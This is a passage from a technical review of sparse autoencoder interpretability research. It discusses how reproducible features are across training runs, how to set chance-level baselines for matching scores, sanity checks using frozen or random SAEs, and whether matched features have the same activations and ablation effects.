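In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on eight layers of PaliGemma 2, a model that takes both images and text, using a new seed and data order. Over 99.5% of best matches between the two runs were at the same position in both dictionaries. The average cosine similarity between features at the same position was 0.93, and 84% of features scored at least 0.9. But both runs started from the same published dictionary, from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the underlying language model. The comparison therefore shows that further training from this dictionary gives similar results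 each time, which their method needs to track each feature through that training. It doesn't show whether an SAE trained from scratch would find the same features.

Gemma Scope's developers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Balagansky and co-workers had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed. Anyone who compares published SAEs should therefore check how they were initialised. Shared initialisation can also make dead features look perfectly consistent, because a feature that never trains keeps its original direction in both runs.

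Agreement between SAEs is uninformative if they were trained to agree. Marks and co-workers, for example, train several SAEs in parallel and add a penalty when their features differ, so a useful comparison would have to be between separately trained groups.

### Training changes that raise agreement

Training for longer is the easiest way to improve agreement. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues counted the features that had a match in every other run, which they called stable, and those that had a match in none. Stable features made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Some of Song and colleagues' SAEs were also still improving when training ended. A low score from a short run may therefore reflect the training budget more than the method.

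Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the weights:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²).

Each direction in D had a fixed length of one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder W. On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test from under 2% to about 35%. The average cosine similarity with the nearest match rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

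The penalty also killed about 90% of the features. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The share of reproducible features rose more than seventeenfold, from 2% of the original dictionary to 35% of the survivors, but their number may have less than doubled, from about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to find out.

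Their baseline is also surprisingly poor. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of directions had a match above 0.7. On the same layer of the same model, Lim and colleagues found that 64% had such a match in both other runs. They used half as many features, which may explain some of the difference. Weight penalties might help much less on an SAE that already trains well.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the surviving features were more useful for steering, that is, whether adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state more often changed its output in the expected way. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, which had no valid explanation. Counting them as failures would give 8.0%.

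Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, take a different approach and link each feature's encoder vector wᵢ to its direction dᵢ by requiring

wᵢ · dᵢ = 1.

In ordinary SAEs, many features have a product close to zero, so adding the feature's own direction to the internal state barely changes its score. To enforce the rule, the method trains a free vector aᵢ and computes

wᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ.

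This removes one way runs can differ without adding a hyperparameter. On Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features, TopK SAEs trained this way agreed more closely than ordinary ones throughout training. In standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features, the method reduced the share of dead features from around 20% to nearly zero, so part of the gain in agreement may come from averaging over fewer dead features. Unlike the weight penalty, the method improves the score without shrinking the dictionary.

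Another option is to accept that each run finds a different selection of features and combine the selections. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the distinct features from many seeds into new SAEs, which were more stable and explained as much of the variance. This method requires training an SAE on each seed first.

### Should consistency be a standard requirement?

Song and colleagues think independent training runs should produce consistent features, mainly for practical reasons. Researchers put a lot of effort into explaining features, and they have to start again if the features change with every run. People who steer models or remove unwanted concepts also assume that features are well defined. When an SAE's training data are private, outsiders can't check an explanation against the data, but knowing that the feature recurs gives them some reason to trust the explanation. Song and colleagues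 also support PW-MCC, a measure of consistency between runs, with a uniqueness theorem and tests on synthetic data.

In 2025, Song, Muhamed and colleagues urged the field to prioritise feature consistency. They keep that call in the title of the 2026 conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, but in its abstract they make the more modest request that researchers report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

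Paulo and Belrose interpret disagreement between runs differently. They see an SAE as one useful way of dividing up a network's internal states and don't expect a universal list of features. On this view, an unstable feature can still be worth studying, and a researcher exploring a model for the first time loses little by using a single run. Song and colleagues accept that single runs are useful for exploration, but want evidence of stability before anyone makes causal or safety claims.

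How much consistency between runs matters depends on the claim. A claim to have listed a network's features has a serious problem if a second run returns a substantially different list. Consistency matters less when steering a model with one feature, because the feature's behaviour in the model is better evidence that it works than its recurrence in other runs. For claims about particular features, the matched cosines of those features are more relevant than the dictionary's average.

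There is a strong case for reporting consistency, since a second run only roughly doubles the training compute and can expose features that depend on the seed. Maximising consistency is much harder to justify, because a developer could raise PW-MCC by choosing a narrower dictionary or a smaller k, and either choice could leave out real features or worsen the reconstruction. Starting both runs from the same dictionary would also raise PW-MCC without making the features more reliable.

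## Setting the chance level

Unrelated features rarely get an MCC of zero, because the matching step picks the highest entries from a large table of correlations, and some entries are high by chance. An evaluator can estimate this chance level before training anything, since it depends mainly on the number of candidates and the amount of data.

### The best of many accidents

Even when a source and an estimate are unrelated, their correlation over n samples won't be exactly zero. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. With 100 samples, its absolute value averages about 0.08, and picking the best of ten unrelated estimates raises that average to about 0.19.

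To get a general formula, multiply each correlation by √n, which makes it approximately a standard normal variable. The chance that such a variable exceeds t in size is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among m candidates, about m·e^(−t²/2) exceed t, and this number drops to one at t = √(2 ln m). Dividing by √n again gives the chance level for the best match:

floor ≈ √(2 ln m / n).

For 4,096 features and 500 samples, this is 0.18. A more exact calculation gives 0.17, and one-to-one matching lowers it a little further, because two sources can't be matched to the same estimate, even if it fits both best by chance.

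The number of samples affects the floor much more than the number of features, m, which appears only inside a logarithm. At 500 samples, going from 4,096 features to 131,072 raises the floor from 0.18 to 0.22, whereas quadrupling the number of samples would halve it. Keeping the floor below 0.05 for an SAE with 16,384 features takes about 7,800 samples.

Choosing the matching on one half of the samples and scoring it on the other, as *ICE-BeeM* does, lowers the chance level to the average size of a single accidental correlation, about 0.8/√n for n scoring samples. With 500 samples split in half, the chance level is about 0.05. Testing the regression on new samples protects R² in the same way. Joshi and colleagues found that R² tested this way stayed near zero for random outputs at every sample size they tried.

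### Where the 0.83 came from

MCC did much worse in the same test. Joshi and colleagues report that pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples (m/n = 0.5). They conclude that the ratio m/n determines how much MCC is inflated, and advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1.

Their own derivation leads to the formula above, in which m and n do not appear as a ratio. With m/n fixed at 0.5, the floor can be almost anything:

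| Features (m) | Samples (n) | √(2 ln m / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.045 |
| 16,384 | 32,768 | 0.024 |

The 0.83 appears beside a predicted value of 0.48, which fits ten features and 20 samples. The predictions for the other ratios also fit ten features, with n falling from 100 to 10. If m was constant, the ratio and the number of samples changed together, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

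Even with only 20 samples, the best of ten unrelated correlations should average about 0.43, and one-to-one matching lowers that to about 0.4, so a small sample doesn't explain 0.83. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to heavy tails in the distribution of correlations at small n, but the heavy-tailed quantity is a rescaled version of the correlation. The correlation itself can't exceed 1, and its tails are lighter than a normal distribution's.

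With four samples, the correlation between two unrelated normal variables is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and noise would give a score of roughly 0.83. The study held out a fifth of its data to test R² and DCI, which is four samples when there are 20 in total. It may have scored MCC on the same held-out fifth, though this is a guess. Whatever the cause, 0.83 should not be quoted as the chance level for m/n = 0.5.

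The 0.1 rule also gives poor guidance for large models. With 4,096 features and 500 samples, the ratio is about 8, far over the limit, yet a score of 0.6 would be well above the floor of 0.18. With five features and 50 samples, the ratio is exactly 0.1, but the formula gives a higher floor of 0.25. The study's other recommendation, to report the score of a random encoder with the same number of features and samples alongside the real score, is better.

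### Rare features break the formula

The formula assumes that correlations are roughly normal, which fails for features that are almost always off. For example, if a true feature and 16,384 unrelated candidates are all on/off and each active on 10 out of a million tokens, the formula gives 0.004 for the best candidate. But a candidate that shares a single active token with the true feature has a correlation of about 0.1 with it. Each candidate has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, but at least one of the 16,384 will share a token about 80% of the time, and the true chance level is then more than 20 times the formula's value.

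The formula also assumes independent samples. Neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic and often a phrase, so a million tokens from a thousand documents contain much less independent information than a million tokens from a million documents. For both reasons, the formula is best used to plan an experiment, and the evaluator should measure the chance level on the actual activations.

### Chance levels for directions

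A correlation over n samples is itself a cosine, between two lists of n numbers with their means removed. The same argument therefore works for directions, with the number of dimensions D in place of n:

floor ≈ √(2 ln m / D).

The chance level for 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M is 0.16, and a closer calculation gives 0.15. Song and colleagues found agreement of about 0.8 between TopK dictionaries, which is far above chance.

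Chance matches are much closer in few dimensions. Two random directions in 8 dimensions have an absolute cosine above 0.6 about 9% of the time. With 16 candidates, the best match exceeds 0.6 in roughly three cases out of four. The formula overestimates the typical best match at 0.83, while a direct calculation gives about 0.68, with a one-to-one average of about 0.6. Song and colleagues report 0.63 for a standard SAE in a synthetic test of this size, which may be little better than chance.

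Real SAEs can also score close to the chance level. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks trained to solve differential equations from physics. It trained three SAEs per network, each with 512 features, on a 128-dimensional layer and matched their directions one-to-one between runs. The average cosine was between 0.265 and 0.270, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries of the same size.

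| Setting | Features | Dimensions | Chance level | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| TopK SAE, Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, physics networks | 512 | 128 | 0.255 | 0.27 |
| Standard SAE, synthetic data | 16 | 8 | About 0.6 | 0.63 |

The SAEs on the physics networks left less than 0.1% of the variance unexplained, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data almost perfectly and still agree with one from another run no better than random directions do. Patil and colleagues think this happened because the layer's activity occupied only a few effective dimensions, which many different sets of directions could describe equally well. They interpret features by their activations instead of their directions, and report that each feature had a counterpart in the other runs whose activations correlated with it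 at 0.81 to 0.86. These correlations also need a chance level, because each is the best match among 512 candidates, all smooth functions of position and time, and smooth functions can easily resemble one another.

### Five baselines and the claims they test

Each of these baselines rules out one possible explanation for a high score. They get harder to beat further down the table, except for null adjustment, which rescales a comparison without changing its difficulty.

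| Baseline | Claim that a score above it supports |
|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | The directions agree more than unrelated directions would |
| Activations shuffled across inputs | The matched features are active on the same inputs |
| Null-adjusted score | As for the baseline used, on a scale that allows comparison between experiments |
| SAE with a frozen random part | The score depends on having learned that part |
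| SAE trained on a random or unrelated network | The features reflect what this network learned |

### Random dictionaries

The evaluator can compute this baseline in minutes by drawing two dictionaries of random directions, the same size as the learned ones, and running the same matching on them.

The usual choice, directions spread evenly in space, can set the chance level too low. A network's internal states vary much more along some directions than others, so two SAEs trained on them may concentrate their features in the same part of the space without sharing any. If the features of two 16,384-feature dictionaries were confined to the same 50 dimensions but otherwise random, the typical best match would be about 0.54 instead of 0.15. That is below 0.8 but above the 0.47 that standard SAEs reached on Pythia-160M.

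For a fairer chance level, the evaluator can draw the random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the internal states. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate an effective dimension from the average squared cosine between unrelated features, as Hyvärinen and Ramkumar did for brain images, and use it in the formula.

### Shuffled activations

To test activations, the evaluator shuffles the order of the inputs for one SAE, then repeats the correlation and matching. All of that SAE's features must be shuffled in the same order, so that each keeps its own distribution and its relations to the others in its dictionary, and only the link between the two SAEs is lost. The average matched correlation after shuffling is the chance level for MCC.

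Deciding whether a single pair of features matches takes a stricter threshold, because comparing two SAEs of 16,384 features each involves 268 million pairs. If chance correlations were normally distributed, limiting the risk of even one false match to 5% would require a threshold of about 6.4/√n for n tokens, or 0.0064 for a million. Rare features would exceed this threshold by chance very often, since two features that each fire on ten tokens and share one have a correlation of about 0.1. Shuffling avoids the need to assume a normal distribution. The evaluator records the largest correlation across all pairs after each of, say, 1,000 shuffles, and accepts only pairs whose correlation in the unshuffled data is above the 95th percentile of those maxima. It makes sense to do this separately for common and rare features, because otherwise chance overlaps between the rarest features will set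 the threshold for all of them.

Shuffling can also make the test far too lenient. Patil and colleagues used it to test correlations between features and physical quantities such as wave steepness. Every quantity had correlations more than five standard deviations above the shuffled ones, because shuffling destroyed the smoothness that any two such functions share. Groppe and colleagues had the same problem when they shuffled the electrodes of scalp maps. Text is less smooth, but shuffling single tokens would still make two features look related merely because both respond to long passages of code. Shuffling whole documents is safer because it keeps each passage intact.

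### Null-adjusted scores

Raw scores from different experiments are hard to compare when their chance levels differ. A common correction, for a score S with chance level S₀, is

adjusted score = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The 0.82 on Pythia-160M becomes 0.79. The 0.63 in 8 dimensions becomes less than 0.1.

Adjustment matters most when features within one dictionary have different chance levels. This happens with cosines between activations, which are never negative in most SAEs. Two unrelated on/off features that are each active on half of all inputs have a cosine of 0.5, while two that are active on 1% have a cosine of 0.01. Without a correction, dense features would seem to recur more reliably than sparse ones. (Pearson correlation avoids this particular problem by subtracting the means.)

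Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which compared 162 vision models. They described each model by 50 dimensions, with non-negative values showing how strongly each dimension applied to each of 22,248 images, and matched the dimensions of every pair of models one-to-one. To correct for density, they shuffled the images for one model in each pair. The adjusted scores, averaged over all the other models, ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of this range.

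They also estimated a ceiling by comparing independent runs on the same model. These runs agreed at a median of 0.84, so 0.54 is about 64% of what this method could be expected to reach. A ceiling like this is useful in any comparison across networks, because the decomposition itself causes some of the disagreement.

### Freezing part of the SAE

To support a claim that a method recovered the true features, researchers often test whether the features are useful, such as whether people or language models can interpret them. These tests also need a chance level. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set one by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in which some part stays random. In a synthetic experiment, they also found that most SAE types reconstructed the data well but missed most of the true features.

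The experiments on real language models used three variants. The first has a frozen decoder, so its directions stay random and only the encoder is trained. The second has a frozen encoder, so the input pattern that activates each feature stays random and only the thresholds and directions are trained. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

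The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active per token. For probing, a classifier uses the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment or programming language. For editing, the experimenter swaps feature activations to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

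| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability hardly changed either. A language model given a written description of each feature predicted which texts would activate it with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

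The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" overstates it. The comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder comes close in probing but falls well behind in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

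The raw numbers also make the gaps look smaller than they are, because the measures don't start at zero. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, so the frozen encoder keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and the frozen decoder keeps 87%. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, but its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. That gap between failure and success is too small for the editing score to be useful for distinguishing the variants, whatever they have learned.

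The soft-frozen variant is the hardest to interpret because it is better described as partly trained than as random. It was never significantly worse at editing, whereas the fully frozen variants were worse in 20 of 24 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting direction, and infer that the SAE succeeds without meaningful directions. But each direction only has to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, far above the chance level of about 0.09 for a dictionary of this size. The encoder is also free to learn.

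Tightening the limit tests this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing was still at 0.637 and editing at 0.681. So directions that are mostly random can still score well on these two measures. The fully frozen decoder's probing accuracy of 0.692 also supports this. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will usually track sentiment by chance, just as one of many random estimates will correlate with a source.

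Low agreement between runs would identify these baselines. Two frozen decoders with different random starts would agree at the chance level of 0.09. Two soft-frozen decoders that both turned as far as possible towards the same true features would agree at only about 0.4. An agreement of 0.8 between independent runs is therefore evidence of learning in a way that high interpretability and good probing accuracy are not.

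### SAEs on networks that learned nothing, or something else

An SAE can train successfully and still reveal little about what a network has learned. Even a network with random weights passes on information about its input, so an SAE may pick up features such as particular words. According to Patil and colleagues, Heap and co-workers found that SAE features from randomly initialised language models can score as well on standard interpretability measures as those from trained models. Heap and co-workers first presented this as a result about SAEs in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They retitled the 2026 conference version *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which shifts the emphasis to the measures.

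Patil and colleagues centred their study on this comparison. For each equation, they assembled 20 or 23 "null" networks, five untrained and the rest trained on other equations. They ran the same analysis on all of them and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null networks' results. The untrained networks test whether a result depends on training, and the others test whether it depends on which equation the network learned.

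Many high correlations were no better than those from the null networks. In the network trained on the heat equation, the best feature correlated with the curvature of the solution at 0.80, but the null networks did just as well on all three quantities tested. The trained network had solved its equation to within 0.1%, but the solution is so smooth that almost any network with that architecture represents it. For another equation, one feature correlated with a term at 0.98, but the null threshold was 0.89, so the result is weaker evidence than the correlation alone suggests.

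The best SAE feature beat the null networks for 13 of 25 quantities, when only one or two would be expected to pass by chance. Linear regressions on the whole layer beat the null networks for 16. The clearest results were for the separate terms of the equation that a network was trained to solve. For a version of Burgers' equation, which describes how shock waves form, a regression recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.99, against a threshold of 0.15. Patil and colleagues had written down this prediction before training the network. The best single feature had a much smaller advantage, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.52.

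Passing the comparison with null networks doesn't establish what a feature represents. One network almost completely failed to solve its equation, yet one of its features passed and correlated at 0.96 with the position of a moving wave. The wave moved so fast that its position was nearly equivalent to time, and the correlation vanished once time was accounted for.

For language models, the corresponding test of reproducibility would be to train two SAEs on an untrained copy of the network and measure their agreement. If agreement were high, the same level of agreement on the trained network would be no evidence about what training added. The SAEs might still have correctly recovered features of the text that any network passes on. The vision results suggest that, without training, it is harder for networks to score well on matching features across different networks than on interpretability,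 since the untrained networks in Mahner and colleagues' comparison scored near the floor.

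## Checking activations, subspaces and effects as well as directions

PW-MCC compares directions, but most uses of an SAE also depend on its activations. A researcher who wants to know which features are present in a text reads the activations. One who switches off a feature subtracts its activation times its direction from the model's internal state. PW-MCC can also be low for two runs whose directions differ but span the same subspace.

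*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can share a direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and identical activations, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports something close to the first case in practice. An SAE trained on data with known features learned two of the true directions with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but neither learned feature was active on any of 500 samples that contained the corresponding true feature.

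### One dictionary, two codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Four directions in a plane are enough to see why:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

Suppose two SAEs have the same dictionary, so their PW-MCC is 1, and two features may be active at once. One encodes the internal state (3, 3) as 3d₁ + 3d₂. The other encodes it as √5·d₃ + √5·d₄, which is (2, 1) + (1, 2). Both codes are exact and equally sparse, but they have no active feature in common.

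The proof builds a dictionary like this for any number of active features, provided there are two or more. An encoder can always swap one pair of directions for the other without changing the reconstruction, although the swap sometimes needs negative activations. Every encoder therefore has a counterpart with the same reconstruction error but different active features, and training on the reconstruction loss does not favor either.

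The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. The dictionary in the proof is extreme, because all its directions lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as there are active features. An SAE restricted to that subspace could not reconstruct a language model's states. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained SAEs have the same problem.

### Comparing codes between runs

To answer it, Nelson and colleagues match the features of two runs by direction and use the same matching to line up their codes. If S and S′ are the sets of active features on one input, after matching, the active-set overlap is

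overlap = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|.

Their second measure is the activation error, the length of the difference between the two codes divided by the average length of a code. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M:

| SAE | Matched cosine | Active-set overlap | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| TopK with negative activations allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |

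An overlap of 0.398 means that the runs share about 23 of their 40 active features on a typical token. That is far above the overlap of about 0.005 expected for two random sets of 40, but it is much less agreement than you would expect from a matched cosine of 0.813. Some of the disagreement comes from features with no real counterpart in the other run, and some from features whose counterparts are active on different tokens.

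The second SAE keeps the 40 activations that are largest in absolute value, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. The runs then share about 31 of 40 active features. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because a matching that ignores sign can pair an ordinary TopK feature with its near-opposite, which is active on different inputs. The gain also depends on the model. On the vision model DINOv2, the same change raised the matched cosine from 0.836 to 0.862, but the overlap only from 0.519 to 0.524.

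*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) instead correlates the activations of each matched pair across many tokens and averages the correlations. This is the activation version of MCC, except that it matches features by direction. It gives every feature equal weight, whereas common features dominate the active-set overlap because they are active on more inputs.

Their comparison of seven methods on CLIP's image encoder shows that the two kinds of agreement can rank methods differently. The table gives four of the seven, each with 12,288 features. MP-SAE chooses active features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. iSAE is Nelson and colleagues' SAE with negative activations and a penalty that discourages ambiguous dictionaries. ConSDL, which Choi and colleagues propose, has no encoder and optimises the activations separately for each input.

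| Method | Matched cosine | Activation correlation | Activation correlation, matched by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.498 |
| MP-SAE | 0.694 | 0.276 | 0.288 |
| iSAE | 0.683 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| ConSDL | 0.780 | 0.744 | 0.745 |

By direction, MP-SAE is well ahead of TopK, but by activation it is well behind.

The last column shows whether matching by direction causes the low correlations. Choi and colleagues recorded each feature's average activation on each of 50,000 images, then matched features by the similarity of these profiles. The correlations hardly changed. The paper reports that methods rank the same under both matchings. This is nearly right, but iSAE overtakes MP-SAE on matched cosine (0.658 against 0.644) when features are matched by activations. For dictionary averages, then, the choice of score matters much more than the choice of matching method.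 Single features may be more sensitive to the matching method, because averaging over each image ignores where in the image a feature is active.

### Ambiguous dictionary or weak encoder

When codes disagree, the cause may be the dictionary or the encoder. Nelson and colleagues separate the two by discarding the trained encoder and computing the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that they call an oracle solver. It picks the direction that best fits the state, adjusts the activations of all the directions picked so far, subtracts the result from the state, and repeats on what remains until it has 40 features. They run it on both dictionaries and measure the overlap again.

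If the encoders' codes disagree but the solver's codes agree, the encoders are causing the disagreement. If the solver's codes disagree too, either the runs learned different directions or the dictionary is badly conditioned, meaning that different small sets of directions can produce nearly the same state. One can measure conditioning within a single run by computing the table of cosines between the directions most likely to be active on an input and finding its eigenvalues λᵢ. The measure is the average of (λᵢ − 1)², which is 0 if the directions are perpendicular. For two directions with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the measure is c², which is 0.8 for d₁ and d₃ in the example.

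On synthetic data with randomly drawn true directions, the encoder was the weak point. With negative activations allowed, the matched cosine was 0.935, but the encoders' overlap was only 0.487, compared with 0.914 for the solver. A more powerful encoder that refines its code over five steps, trained with the conditioning penalty, raised the overlap to 0.997. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap when they kept a trained dictionary fixed and optimised the activations for each input. For a ReLU SAE with about 6,000 features, this raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.780 to 0.962. For a TopK SAE that had mostly learned wrong directions, the correlation stayed at 0.048.

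Pythia-160M gave the opposite result. The solver's overlap was lower than the encoders' for every type of SAE. With TopK, the solver's overlap was 0.350 and the encoders' was 0.398. With negative activations, the figures were 0.398 and 0.631. The conditioning penalty raised the solver's overlap to 0.472 even though the matched cosine fell slightly, which suggests that ambiguity in the dictionary was part of the problem. But the penalty lowered the encoders' overlap to 0.526. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but an overlap of only 0.375.

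A low overlap from the solver is hard to interpret because the solver isn't a true oracle. It never revises a choice, so a small difference between two dictionaries can change its first pick and most of those that follow. A trained encoder computes all its scores in one step and may react less to small differences. A high overlap from the solver is therefore good evidence that the dictionary determines the code, but a low overlap doesn't prove that the code is ambiguous.

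### Stable and unstable features

Averages over a dictionary don't show which features to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues gave each feature its own score. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and varied only the initial weights. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated probability that the feature reappears is

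p̂ = (number of runs with a match) / 95.

A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The large number of runs makes these labels much more reliable than labels from two or three runs. A feature that reappears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of reappearing in both of two other runs, so researchers using three runs would often label it stable. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of p̂ for such a feature is 0.05. More training did not remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

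To measure how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero. Stable features were active more than twice as often, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still hardly changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. The pattern was the same for GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers replaced the model's internal state with the altered reconstruction. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain why unstable features matter less. But these results are averages over random groups, so a few unstable features may matter a great deal.

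They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed across a wide range of cosine thresholds, although the features' explanations could still score highly, as in Heap and co-workers' study. This is good evidence that the stable features in the trained model depend on what it learned, and not just on properties of text that any network would pass on.

In their experiments on the same GPT-2 layer, 76–81% of features were stable in standard ReLU SAEs, compared with 50–62% in TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. However, the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance, so they may have been more stable partly because their task was easier.

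### Different directions in the same subspace

If a feature has no match in another run, that run may have missed it or may have represented the same subspace with different directions. Suppose one run learns two perpendicular directions and another learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees within their plane. Both pairs span the same plane, but all four absolute cosines between the runs are 0.71. One-to-one matching would therefore give an average of 0.71, and a threshold of 0.8 would count no shared features.

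A measure of subspace overlap uses all the cosines. If each run has r perpendicular directions, it is

subspace overlap = (1/r) Σᵢⱼ (dᵢ · d′ⱼ)².

In the example this is (4 × 0.5)/2 = 1. Matching does worse as the number of dimensions grows. Some rotations of four perpendicular directions make every cosine 0.5, and some rotations of sixteen make them all 0.25, while the subspace overlap stays at 1. MCC and linear R² differ in the same way when the sources are known.

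Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features behave partly like this. They took all the unstable directions in one run and found the axes that captured most of the variation among them. These axes captured the unstable directions of other runs about as well as those runs' own axes did. They also trained a simple classifier to identify unstable features from their directions alone. Its F1 score was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. It did almost as well on runs it wasn't trained on.

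The shared subspace is large, though. The unstable directions were spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. A random 500-dimensional subspace captures on average 65% of the squared length of any set of directions, so a subspace score should be compared with this chance level. The classifier is stronger evidence, because it has to distinguish unstable directions from all the others.

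A simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions supports the rotation account only in part. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and separate SAEs recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the corresponding learned features reappeared only about 25% of the time. Rotation within the plane would have given a much higher figure, because a cosine cutoff of 0.7 accepts directions across a quarter of the circle. Even if each run had chosen 20 different directions in the plane, nearly all of them would have matched by chance. The learned directions probably also had components outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in real models.

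### Whether matched features have the same effect

Researchers often edit a model by ablating a feature, which means subtracting its contribution from the internal state. Suvorikova and colleagues work out when two features should have similar effects. If the later layers respond linearly, a matrix J turns any change in the internal state into a change in the output, and

effect similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jd and Jd′.

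Activation similarity is thus an upper limit on effect similarity, so features that are rarely active together cannot have similar effects. The cosine between d and d′ does not limit effect similarity, because J can map two perpendicular directions to the same change in the output. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for small edits.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured the effects directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and matched their features by direction. Ablating a feature on every patch of an image changes the model's output by some amount δ, and ablating its match from another run changes it by δ′. The error is

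ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 new images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the effects is at most half the size of the first effect. Li called a match strong if the cosines between the directions and between the encoder vectors were both above 0.7.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
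| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 89% |

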